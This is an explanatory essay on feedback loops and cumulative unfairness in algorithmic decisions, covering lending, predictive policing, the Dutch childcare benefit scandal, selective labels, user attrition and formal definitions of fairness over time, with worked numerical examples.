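A bank's refusals can create feedback in two ways. If the bank does not follow up the people it refuses, it has to build its next model from the people it accepted. If refused applicants also stop applying, the bank gets no new information about them.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on such effects and sorts them by what a decision changes. All five types of feedback loop it identifies can occur in lending. Refusals may discourage similar people from applying. A loan may change how able the borrower is to repay, or it may change only their credit score. The bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. And if it charges someone more because they look risky, the larger payments may cause the default it predicted.

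| Loop | What the decision changes | Bias it can affect | Per-decision metric it can flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies or stays | Representation | Average error |
| Individual | The person's real circumstances | Historical | Error rate of the next decision |
| Feature | The person's record | Measurement | False positive rate, if earlier flags count as proof |
| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | Representation | Equal opportunity; match between forecasts and records |
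| Outcome | The outcome itself | Measurement | Calibration |

Representation bias means the data do not reflect the population. Historical bias means the data are accurate but describe differences that earlier unfair treatment helped to create. Measurement bias means a recorded fact is a poor stand-in for what it should measure. The published classification does not include the metrics in the last column.

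In the outcome loop, a metric can hide the problem. Suppose a borrower has a 12% risk of default at the ordinary interest rate, but a model predicts 20%. The bank raises the rate, and the larger payments push the risk up to 20%, so the prediction is now perfectly calibrated.

Feedback can also reduce bias. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender system started with data that understated one group's interest in an item, and users' later clicks corrected the error.

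### Patrols that produce their own records

In predictive policing, officers patrol where past crime records are concentrated and add new records there. Crime they would have found by patrolling elsewhere never enters the data.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a past crime record, and its colour shows which of two districts the record came from. Every day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the district that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

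Suppose 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B find a crime. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% of them to B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, the first 1,000 visits produce roughly 50 records from A and 55 from B. B then has more balls, so it gets more visits, which produce more records, even though crime has not changed. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

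The drift can be very slow. Ignoring chance, B's records grow in proportion to A's records raised to the power 1.1. If each district starts with 100 records, A's must multiply by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before B gets twice as many patrols as A, which takes about 2.9 million visits. The drift is faster if the crime rates differ more, or if the system discards old records so that new ones count for more.

When crime rates are nearly equal, the starting records may matter more in practice. With exactly equal rates, the urn model settles at a random split near its starting one instead of converging to an even split. If heavier policing in the past left 600 records from one district and 400 from the other, the first will keep getting about 60% of the patrols. An evaluator who compared the forecasts with recorded crime would see a good match, because the records follow the patrols.

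The correction discards some of the records. After an officer finds a crime, the system draws a second ball at random and keeps the record only if that ball has the other district's colour. Suppose B gets 900 of 1,000 visits and A gets 100. Officers find about 99 crimes in B and 10 in A. The rule keeps 10% of B's records and 90% of A's, leaving 9.9 and 9, which matches the true ratio of 11 to 10.

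Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they do not depend on where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the urn model's formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct share. If reports have a tenth of the weight, B gets about 62%. Both figures assume that residents report crime at its true rate.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents, one of which should have received 57% of patrols. The urn model sent every patrol to that district when it used only discovered crimes. The algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, swung widely from one run to the next, but fluctuated around the right share once the researchers filtered its data. The filter relies on officers detecting crime equally well in both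 districts, so it will not remove the bias if they record more of what they see in one.

### A trial in Los Angeles

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler looked for this kind of harm in a randomised trial that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a police analyst, picked at random, had chosen the boxes, and officers did not know which.

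The racial breakdown of arrests among Black, Latino and white people was similar on days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it did not. Total arrests in each division did not differ significantly either. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside boxes the algorithm had chosen, but those boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

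Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, but random assignment and blinded officers make the comparison fairly strong. The comparison does not contradict the urn model, because the algorithm used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be justified for systems that use data on arrests, or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

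The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, so it would not detect a bias that both shared. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions and shared one crime history, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a bias that built up in that history over months. It counted arrests but did not show whether officers kept stopping the same residents.

### Dutch families under repeated suspicion

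Records can also direct attention to particular people. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for checking. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), when the model selected parents, the authority suspended their benefits and investigated them. The privacy association IAPP reported that the model used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, and learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims.

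The authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters from 2013 to 2020. It contained 270,000 names, including the names of children and innocent parents who claimed childcare benefit, according to Dutch News (2021). *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* (NL Times) reports that the data protection authority found that an anonymous tip could be enough to put someone on the list and that nobody could get off it. A press article in the AI Incident Database says that being on the list raised a parent's risk score in the childcare benefit system. One suspicion could therefore lead to further checks even if the parent had done nothing new, which makes this a feature loop in the classification above.

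In *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* (2022), the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, analysed data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018. The table shows how many times as often each measure affected people of foreign origin as people of Dutch origin.

| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.4 | 5.7 |
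| Selection because the benefit was large | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Fraud investigation through a childcare provider | 16.1 | programme ended |
| Label of "intent or gross negligence" | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Presence on the blacklist (indicative only) | 5.3 | 3.9 |

The institute found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, which left the tax authority to prove otherwise in individual cases. The harm also compounded, because parents labelled "intent or gross negligence" could not get a repayment plan based on what they could afford, so they owed the full amount even if their income was too low to pay it.

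The official evidence establishes unequal scrutiny, and the blacklist provided a way for it to recur, but the figures do not show how many times the authority checked each family or person. The ratios also fell between 2014 and 2018, so they do not show that the disparity kept growing, although the authority changed some of its methods in between.

According to Amnesty International, the tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the costs. Money wrongly taken from an honest parent would count towards that total. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021, but the data protection authority later said that "very little has changed", Dutch News reported in *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

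### Rejections that never turn out to be wrong

A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, whereas a fraud investigation may clear someone who was wrongly suspected. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because only accepted applicants receive a label such as "repaid" or "defaulted". If a model underestimates how likely a group's members are to repay, the lender refuses most of them and collects few outcomes that could expose the mistake. It then trains the next model on the same one-sided data.

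The lender's fairness figures have the same flaw. Suppose two groups each contain 100 creditworthy applicants, and the lender accepts 90 from one and 45 from the other. Equal opportunity compares these acceptance rates, so the true gap is 45 percentage points. But the lender learns whether applicants are creditworthy only if it accepts them, so every applicant it knows to be creditworthy got a loan. It therefore calculates a rate of 100% for both groups and a gap of zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the measured equal opportunity gap is always zero when an evaluator uses only accepted people. Other fairness measures can also show no gap among accepted people when the whole population has one.

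The paper's method, SELLF, uses a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, then calculates fairness from real outcomes where they exist and from predictions for everyone else. Errors in these predictions can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose 70% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 are creditworthy. If the lender refuses 60% of group 2 and the model overestimates repayment among those refused by 15 percentage points, group 2's estimated creditworthy share rises by 0.6 × 15 = 9 points to 69%, and the 10-point gap appears to be only 1 point.

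To limit such errors, SELLF gives more weight to accepted people who resemble those the lender usually refuses. This works only if the lender has accepted some of these people, so SELLF also penalises decision rules that separate accepted and refused applicants too sharply. In practice, the lender then accepts some doubtful applicants partly to learn about them.

The researchers tested SELLF in three simulations, with starting populations based on American credit scores, American criminal records and results from a Brazilian school exam. They assumed the rules for how people changed after each decision. The fairness measure was equal opportunity for loans, equal accuracy for bail, and equal shares of qualified students for a course that prepared them for the exam. The target was a gap of at most 5 percentage points.

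| Decision program | Gap, loans | Profit, loans | Gap, bail | Gap, exam course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores fairness | 0.38 | 625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Pursues fairness among accepted people | 0.37 | 627 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Same method, with access to every outcome | 0.05 | 157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

In the loan simulation, SELLF nearly closed the gap but earned about 60% less than the program that ignored fairness. A version that rejected the least promising applicants and experimented only with the others kept the gap at 0.05 and earned 326. No program met the target for the exam course, in which students' qualifications depended heavily on where they started.

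Lending to doubtful applicants to learn whether they repay can also harm some of them, because those who default end up with a lower score. The fairness gap does not measure that harm.

### Average error falls as badly served people leave

People can also drop out of the data by choosing to stop using a system. A speech recogniser that often misunderstands a minority accent will lose many of the users who have it. When the company retrains the software on speech from the remaining users, the software may get even worse at understanding that accent.

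Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the number of users in each group with a simple rule:

users next month = users this month × share who stay + newcomers

In the simplest version, the share of a group that leaves each month equals the group's error rate. Suppose 900 majority users and 100 minority users join every month, and the software makes errors on 10% of majority requests and 30% of minority requests. Each group grows until departures equal arrivals, at a size equal to its monthly newcomers divided by its error rate. Suppose the company then retrains the software on its current users, which lowers the majority's error rate to 9% and raises the minority's to 40%.

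| | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 10% | 12% |
| One month later | 1,710 | 170 | 9% | 11.8% |
| Long run, same software | 9,000 | 333 | 3.6% | 10.7% |
| Long run, after retraining | 10,000 | 250 | 2.4% | 9.8% |

Average error falls before retraining, although the software has not improved for anyone. It falls again after retraining, even though minority users now get worse service and stay an average of 2.5 months instead of 3.3. This happens because the average covers only current users, and most of those the software served badly have left.

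Groups that start out equal can also become unequal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size and a model that was about equally accurate for both. Small random differences led a few more people to leave one group, and retraining then favoured the other. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost disappeared. Pagan and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated recommender system whose users left if it did not recommend a particular item. The group that was less interested in the item shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

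Hashimoto and colleagues address this by training the model to reduce the worst losses instead of the average loss. The company does not need to know who belongs to which group, because the method gives more weight to whichever examples the model handles badly. In the two-group simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%.

They also tested it with text-completion software trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Participants retyped tweets with the software's help and said whether they would keep using it. Among those who retyped African-American English, the method raised the share who said they would from 70% to 85%, and it lowered the share slightly among the others. These figures come from survey answers by people who may not speak the dialect, and the researchers simulated the long-run effect on user numbers. They advise against using the method for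 decisions about loans, criminal risk or admissions, because the examples it treats as badly served may not match the groups that suffer discrimination.

In this model, people leave according to their group's average error. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, instead simulates loan applicants who react to their own decision histories. Applicants who could have repaid leave after two refusals in a row. Refused applicants also leave if, among ten people they know, the lender has refused a larger share of their own group than of the other group. Applicants whom the lender correctly refuses also leave.

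The simulation compared a lender without a fairness rule to lenders that each followed one of three rules. The causal rule requires that a person's chance of approval at a future date would be the same if they belonged to the other group. Long-term unfairness measures how much group membership changes outcomes as the effects of decisions build up, and a score of zero means perfect fairness.

| Lender's rule, at round five | Applicants remaining | Gap in retention between groups | Long-term unfairness | Accuracy |
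|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 14.0 points | 0.24 | 73% |
| Equal opportunity | 22% | 3.6 points | 0.33 | 69% |
| Demographic parity | 18% | 2.8 points | 0.61 | 69% |
| Causal rule | 24% | 1.6 points | 0.05 | 68% |

The lender without a fairness rule was the most accurate, and it also appeared fairer than the lenders that followed equal opportunity or demographic parity. But disadvantaged applicants had left it much faster than advantaged applicants, with a retention gap of 27 points by the second round. When the researchers kept everyone in the population, this lender's unfairness was higher. Under demographic parity, the advantaged group left faster instead.

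The data are synthetic, and the rule for leaving is an assumption. The rule is also severe, since no lender kept even a quarter of its applicants for five rounds. Real borrowers may tolerate more refusals, especially if they have no other lender. Benefits claimants who leave may give up money they are entitled to.

Departures can also distort person-level measures. An evaluator who counts wrongful refusals per person only among current applicants will miss the people with the worst histories. The count has to include everyone who ever applied, even though the lender may know nothing about what happened to people after they left.

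## Defining fairness over a whole history of decisions

The simulated lenders looked more or less fair depending on whether researchers counted loans, credit scores, wealth or the people who stayed. Researchers also disagree about how to judge a series of decisions as a whole, and the same series can be fair under one definition and unfair under another.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good plumbers. Every week for ten weeks, a website sends one well-paid job to one of them. On an alternating schedule, Ana gets the job in odd weeks and Ben gets it in even weeks. On a fixed schedule, Ana gets all ten jobs. Let a(t) be 1 if Ana gets the job in week t and 0 if she doesn't, and define b(t) the same way for Ben.

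### Ten jobs and two plumbers

Fairness at every step requires the gap between the two people to stay within a tolerance ε at each decision:

|a(t) − b(t)| ≤ ε for every t

Both schedules fail this test equally, with a gap of 1 every week, because the job can't be split. The website could pass by tossing a coin each week, which equalises chances instead of results. But it would also pass if it tossed one coin at the start and gave the winner all ten jobs. Before that toss, each plumber has a 50% chance of getting the job in any given week, yet one of them will get nothing. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) calls fairness that considers only the current step "myopic".

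A second definition compares totals over a period:

|Σ a(t) − Σ b(t)| ≤ ε

The alternating schedule passes because each person gets five jobs, and the fixed schedule fails because one person gets all ten. Gohar and colleagues describe a version for groups called *return parity*, which requires two groups to have nearly equal expected long-run rewards. Adding up rates from periods with different demand can mislead. In the earlier two-year lending example, the two groups had equal acceptance rates in each year, so their yearly rates have equal sums even though their overall rates differed. The *long-term benefit rate* avoids this problem by dividing the total number of loans by the total number of creditworthy applicants.

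Equal totals are also the wrong target if one person deserves more. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, consider websites that rank people or their listings. Searchers look mostly at the top result, so two nearly identical candidates can receive very different amounts of attention. No single ranking can correct this, but a series can. Their definition requires each person's total attention to be proportional to their total relevance:

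Σ attention(Ana) / Σ relevance(Ana) = Σ attention(Ben) / Σ relevance(Ben)

One measure of unfairness takes the gap between the total attention each person has received and the total they deserved, then adds up these gaps. Suppose there is one unit of attention to give each week, and Ana and Ben each deserve half of it. After ten weeks, unfairness is 0 if they take turns getting the whole unit, and 10 if the same person gets it every week.

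Relevance, however, comes from the system's own scores. If the website wrongly gives Ana all the relevance and Ben none, the fixed schedule has an unfairness of 0. Biega and colleagues also note that their measure does not account for how unfairness is spread across individuals. Ten people who each miss one deserved job add as much to the total as one person who misses ten.

Waiting for a turn can take a long time. In tests with Airbnb listings, unfairness grew steadily when the ranking never changed. When only the top listing received attention, reordering brought unfairness close to zero about once every *n* rankings, where *n* is the number of listings (1,728 for Geneva).

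### Consistency with the past

*Individual Fairness in Hindsight* compares each decision with earlier decisions about similar people. Let x(t) be how favourable the decision at time t is, let d be the distance between two people on an agreed scale of relevant differences, and let K be how much treatment may vary per unit of distance. The paper proposes two rules:

- *Fairness-across-time*: |x(t) − x(s)| ≤ K × d for any two times t and s.
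- *Fairness-in-hindsight*: x(t) ≥ x(s) − K × d whenever t comes after s.

Fairness-in-hindsight lets treatment improve over time but not get worse. Because Ana and Ben are equally qualified, d is 0, and both schedules break both rules as soon as one plumber gets nothing after the other has had a job. This makes the rules of little use for sharing out something scarce.

Fairness-in-hindsight suits loans better than fairness-across-time. Suppose a bank enters a new market without knowing whether young people default more often. Under fairness-across-time, it must lend every later 18-year-old the same amount it lent the first, even after it learns that the amount was a mistake. Fairness-in-hindsight lets the bank lend everyone a small amount while it learns, then raise the amount for applicants who are likely to repay. The bank's average loss from not knowing the market at the start shrinks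 towards zero in a wide range of settings.

This disadvantages the people who applied during the learning phase. An applicant who received a small loan was treated fairly by this definition, even if an identical applicant gets ten times as much a year later. A bank that always refuses people like Ben also satisfies both rules, however many times it refuses him.

### Definitions that need a memory

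Suppose there is one job a week, and Ana gets the first five and Ben the next five. Their totals are equal, but Ben waits five weeks for any work. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. Another sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan, but the first leaves B's population unprotected for longer.

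Their general definition scores a history at chosen checkpoints:

fairness = W(U(t₁), U(t₂), …, U(tₖ))

U(t) lists how well each person has done by time t, and W combines the lists into one score. *Long-term* fairness is checked only at the end, *periodic* fairness at regular intervals and *anytime* fairness at every step. *Bounded* fairness is checked whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

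Alamdari and colleagues also define the *overall unfairness* to one person as the sum, over all steps, of that person's running total minus the average running total. On the alternating schedule, Ben is half a job below the average after each of the five odd weeks and level with it after each even week, so his sum is 5 × (−0.5) = −2.5.

| Schedule | Gap each week | Gap in final totals | Overall unfairness to Ben |
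|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Ana's five jobs, then Ben's five | 1 | 0 | −12.5 |
| Always Ana | 1 | 10 | −27.5 |

Overall unfairness is the only one of the three measures that distinguishes all three schedules. It can still miss harm, because being ahead in one period cancels out being behind in another. If Ben trails for a year and then leads by the same amount for a year, his sum is zero, even if he lost his flat in the first year.

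A program whose only input is this week's job cannot alternate between people, because it has no record of who got the last one. In a Markov decision process, the state therefore has to include a record of past treatment. Alternating requires remembering only who got the last job, but a running total can grow without limit, and Alamdari and colleagues prove that no finite memory can track such a total. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* proposes giving past treatment less weight as it ages. If there is one job a week and each job loses 10% of its weight every week, a running total can never exceed 10. But a job lost a year ago then has about 0.4% of its original weight, although the debts it caused may not have shrunk.

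### A fair steady state

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, judge a policy by where it eventually leads. Let μ be the distribution of credit scores in a group, and let P contain the probabilities of moving from one score to another under the lender's policy. A steady state satisfies

μ = μP

for each group, which means that individuals' scores may change but the distribution does not. The lender looks for a policy whose steady state is also fair, for example because it accepts creditworthy people in both groups at equal rates.

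A standard theorem guarantees that the population will reach this state from any starting point if people can eventually move from any score to any other and their movements do not follow a fixed cycle. If the two scores are "got the job" and "did not", the fixed schedule breaks the first condition because it permanently excludes Ben. Strict alternation breaks the second because the two plumbers take turns in a fixed cycle. A weekly coin toss meets both conditions.

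The theorem implies that a one-off subsidy cannot change the steady state, although it may help people in the meantime. A lasting change requires different lending rules, different chances of repayment or a different effect of loans on scores.

People can be treated unfairly for a long time before the system reaches the steady state. In a simulation based on American criminal records, one version of the policy learned from past data and then kept updating. The gap between groups averaged about 2.5 percentage points over the 200 steps, though it ended at 1.0. Datasets often record reoffending at two-year intervals, and at that pace 200 steps would take 400 years, though most of the change might come much sooner. The steady state also does not show who has the lowest scores. Someone at the bottom with a 1% chance of moving up each year will wait a century on average.

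### Equal group totals and the person who bears the losses

Alamdari and colleagues tested their method on simulated loans, using a fairness score based on the difference between the total number of loans each of two groups received. A bank could get a perfect score while giving all of one group's loans to a single borrower.

Suppose two groups each have ten qualified members, and a system wrongly refuses one person from each group every week for ten weeks. In group 1 it refuses a different person each time, and in group 2 it refuses the same woman each time. The groups have equal losses each week and in total, but the woman in group 2 bears all of her group's losses.

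Person-level measures reveal this. Let Lᵢ be person i's total loss over their decision history. Three summaries are useful:

- the average Lᵢ among the tenth of people who lost most
- the share of people whose Lᵢ reaches a threshold c
- the concentration of losses, for example the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone loses equally and close to 1 when one person in a large population bears everything

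The table shows the summaries for the earlier example of 1,000 qualified people who each face ten decisions. For n people with average loss L̄, the Gini coefficient is Σᵢ Σⱼ |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| / (2n²L̄). It is 0 in group 1 and 0.9 in group 2.

| Summary | Independent errors | Errors always on the same 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful rejections per person | 1 | 1 |
| Average in the worst tenth | 2.8 | 10 |
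| Share with three or more | 7% | 10% |
| Share with five or more | 0.2% | 10% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A threshold of three barely separates the two cases, while a threshold of five separates them clearly. An evaluator who chose the threshold after seeing the data could therefore make the difference look small or large. It is better to set the threshold in advance, at the point where people's losses start to rise steeply, such as when their savings run out. Independent errors produce a Gini coefficient of 0.50 by chance, so comparing a system's coefficient with that baseline matters more than the coefficient itself.

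Any measure of concentration should always be reported with the average harm. If the system wrongly rejected each of the 1,000 people ten times, the Gini coefficient would be 0 because the harm was spread equally. Most of the formal definitions of fairness have a similar weakness. They compare people with one another, so a website that sent neither Ana nor Ben any work would satisfy them. Each person's loss is still cumulative harm, even if everyone else has lost as much.

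Economists' *welfare functions* also summarise results across people. The sum of Ana's and Ben's jobs is 10 on either schedule, so an evaluator who reports only the sum cannot distinguish the two. The minimum, often called Rawlsian welfare, is 5 on the alternating schedule and 0 on the fixed one. The product, called Nash welfare, is 25 on the alternating schedule and 0 on the fixed one.

### Fair parts that make an unfair whole

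People who deal with several organisations could still be treated unfairly even if every organisation met its chosen definition of fairness. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves this for several kinds of combined system.

In one example, half of group A has high qualifications and half has low qualifications, while everyone in group B has medium qualifications. A college admits 100% of applicants with high qualifications, 75% with medium and 50% with low, so both groups have an average admission rate of 75%. Suppose everyone applies to two such colleges that decide independently.

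| | Admitted by one college | Admitted by at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high | 100% | 100% |
| Group A, low | 50% | 75% |
| Group A average | 75% | 87.5% |
| Group B | 75% | 93.75% |

Members of group A are now twice as likely not to get into any college, although each college admits both groups equally. Dwork and Ilvento don't treat this as a clear injustice, because the second application brought everyone's chances closer together.

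Combining decisions can also widen the gap between two people's chances. Suppose two applicants' qualifications differ by 10 points, and fairness allows their chances of admission at each college to differ by no more than that. Each college admits one with probability 20% and the other with probability 10%. If both apply to five colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 67% and 41%, a gap of 26 points. The gap would nearly close if both applied to fifty colleges, but few people can apply to that many.

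Competition between systems can do more damage. Suppose a job advertiser bids to show its advert on 80% of visits by qualified women, whether or not they are mothers. A seller of household goods bids on 75% of visits by new mothers and 25% of visits by other women, and always outbids the job advertiser. New mothers then see the job advert on 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of visits, and other women see it on 60%. If the job advertiser notices that it reaches too few women, it may bid more for all of them. The extra adverts go mainly to women the seller isn't bidding on, so the totals for men and women can become equal while new mothers still see the advert less often. The job advertiser may not be able to detect this, because it often cannot lawfully collect data on who is a parent.

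The website could fix this by choosing an advertiser at random before either one bids. With equal odds, every qualified woman would see the job advert on 40% of visits, but more spaces would stay empty. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot safely establish whether a whole system is fair or unfair.

### Who answers for inherited disadvantage

Neither advertiser intended to keep jobs from mothers. On the narrowest view of responsibility, each decision-maker answers only for its own decision, so an employer who treats equal applications equally has done nothing wrong, even if applicants' qualifications differ because their schools were unequal. The employer did not run the schools, usually cannot tell why an applicant lacks a skill, and may lose business to a competitor if it hires without considering that skill.

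Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, rejects this view. The argument has four steps:

1. Injustice can leave people with less money, worse health or fewer skills, and accurate data record these facts. More accurate data will not remove the problem.
2. A decision-maker who takes an injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision becomes involved in that injustice and is no longer a bystander.
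3. If the decision also makes the victim worse off, it compounds the injustice, and the decision-maker shares responsibility for the additional harm.
4. That a decision would compound an injustice is therefore a reason against it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Hellman's clearest case is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abuse raises her risk of dying, so a life insurer that prices risk accurately charges her more, and the violence then costs her money as well. A harder case is Aliyah, who went to an unjustly underfunded school. An employer rejects her because she lacks skills, not because of the school. Hellman argues that the employer is still partly responsible, though less so than the state, because it chooses its hiring criteria knowing that schooling in its society is unjust. Hellman's *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) revives this reasoning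 from a 1969 case in which a US court barred a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

The second step is the most disputable. Almost any trait has some injustice in its history, and it is unclear how remote an effect must be before it stops being "immediate". Hellman gives the example of Darnell, who earns less because employers discriminated against him. A lender that replaces income with credit history may still be relying on a later effect of the same discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, argues that some of the principle's intuitive appeal comes from a separate duty of proportionality.

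*Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) offers an alternative that doesn't depend on the causes of anyone's disadvantage. Eidelson's first premise is that inequality does special harm when it follows visible identities such as race. Employers learn to use race as a proxy for skill, and people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire skills, which confirms the stereotype. Segregation concentrates the losses in the same neighbourhoods and networks, and stigma makes other people less willing to help. His second premise is that accurate selection on merit tends to reproduce these patterns. Together, the two premises give a reason to limit such selection, even if the decision-maker could predict everyone's performance perfectly.

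The two views differ on isolated victims. If a man's insurance premium rises because he was injured in an assault, Hellman's principle applies to him, but Eidelson's argument applies only weakly unless the price contributes to a wider social pattern. Eidelson's argument would apply to a racial gap that arose without any identifiable wrong.

The legal theorist Joseph Fishkin asks instead how much depends on each decision. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) applies his idea of a *bottleneck*, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is an absolute bar rather than a mild preference. Fishkin gives the example of a society in which only warriors have wealth and respect, and a test at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if all children had the same training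 and the test were accurate, a child with a talent for writing or crafts would have no way to succeed. He therefore wants more routes to success and also less competition for each role, since more routes alone would not help much if they all led to the same fixed number of jobs.

Each view would have an evaluator of Darnell's lender count something different.

| View | What to count | Question about Darnell's loan |
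|---|---|---|
| Each answers for its own decision | Unequal treatment of people with the same file | Would the lender accept a white applicant with his income? |
| Hellman | Losses from decisions that rely on the effects of earlier injustice | How much worse are his terms because discrimination cut his pay? |
| Eidelson | Changes in gaps between socially visible groups | Does the lending policy leave Black families further behind? |
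| Fishkin | How many people and opportunities depend on the decision, and how strictly | Can he borrow elsewhere, and what does he lose if he can't? |

The narrow view is more convincing about blame than about measurement. A lender may not be at fault for Darnell's low salary, but leaving that history out of the count would hide the loss from regulators and others who could address it. Hellman's count is the hardest to carry out because it requires an estimate of what Darnell would have earned without discrimination, and the lender's files contain only what he earns now.

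## Estimating cumulative effects from linked records and experiments

Every estimate of cumulative harm depends on a counterfactual, such as what Darnell would have earned without discrimination. A log records what happened to people under the decisions they received, but the harm is the difference between that and what would have happened under other decisions. Linked logs can show that rejections fall on the same people more often than the independence baseline predicts, but not how those rejections affected them.

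### From a log to a causal question

An analyst first has to link decisions by person. This is easy if every record carries the same ID, as at pymetrics, and impossible if agencies share neither an ID nor personal details. If they share personal details but no ID, analysts can match on names and dates of birth. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) linked child protection files to hospital records in Colorado by full name, date of birth and gender. For nearly all the children, the estimated probability of a correct match was at least 95%. A missed match makes a child who went to hospital look healthy. If missed matches are equally common under the two policies being compared, they mostly shrink the estimated effect. But if one group changes names or addresses more often, they can distort comparisons between groups.

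The analyst then chooses the study period, which should start before the first decision in question. A study that starts with applicants to a second lender, for example, leaves out everyone who gave up after the first refusal. A short period misses slow consequences such as eviction, but over a long one, more people drop out of the records.

Outcome data should come from outside the system to avoid the feedback that affects arrest and repayment records. Tax records, hospital admissions and eviction filings depend much less on what the decision-maker chose to look at.

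Finally, the analyst has to name the alternative policy, because the algorithm's estimated effect depends on what it is compared with. An automated fraud check may look harmful compared with no checks and harmless compared with checks by overworked staff, and both results can be correct.

### A cumulative effect that equal scores conceal

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a first loan, and the lender accepts half of them by lottery. A loan gives people a chance to build a credit record. A year later, 80% of those accepted have a high credit score, compared with 40% of those refused. All 2,000 then apply to a second lender, which sees only the score and accepts 90% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers.

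| First round | High scorers accepted in second round | Low scorers accepted in second round | Total accepted in second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 720 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |
| Refused | 360 of 400 | 180 of 600 | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |

The first decision was made by lottery, so the two groups were alike at the start and the 24-point gap is an effect of that decision. The gap equals the 40-point difference in the share of high scorers multiplied by the 60-point difference in acceptance rates between high and low scorers.

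An auditor who compares people with equal scores finds no gap. High scorers have a 90% chance of acceptance by the second lender and low scorers a 30% chance, whether or not the first lender accepted them. The second lender treats equal files equally, but the first decision did lasting harm by affecting people's scores, much as early decisions did by affecting work experience in the iterated audit.

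### Why leaving the score out can also fail

In this example, the auditor could ignore the score and compare the two lottery groups. That doesn't work if the auditor is asking about both decisions and only the first was random.

Suppose everyone has $1,000 in savings at the end of the second year. A high score adds $2,000, because it lets people borrow and rent more cheaply, and being accepted by the second lender adds another $1,000. If both lenders accept everyone, 80% of people have high scores and average savings are $1,000 + 0.8 × $2,000 + $1,000 = $3,600. If both refuse everyone, 40% have high scores and average savings are $1,000 + 0.4 × $2,000 = $1,800. The true effect of accepting everyone twice rather than refusing everyone twice is therefore $3,600 − $1,800 = $1,800 per person on average.

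| Method | Estimated effect of two acceptances |
|---|---|
| Compare people accepted twice with people refused twice | $2,672 |
| Make the same comparison among people with equal scores | $1,000 |
| True effect | $1,800 |

The first estimate is too high because the second lender uses the score to decide whom to accept. About 92% of the people accepted twice are high scorers, although a first loan gives only 80% of people a high score. Among people refused twice, only 9% are high scorers, compared with 40% of everyone the first lender refused. The second estimate is too low because it removes the $800 that the first loan added by improving scores.

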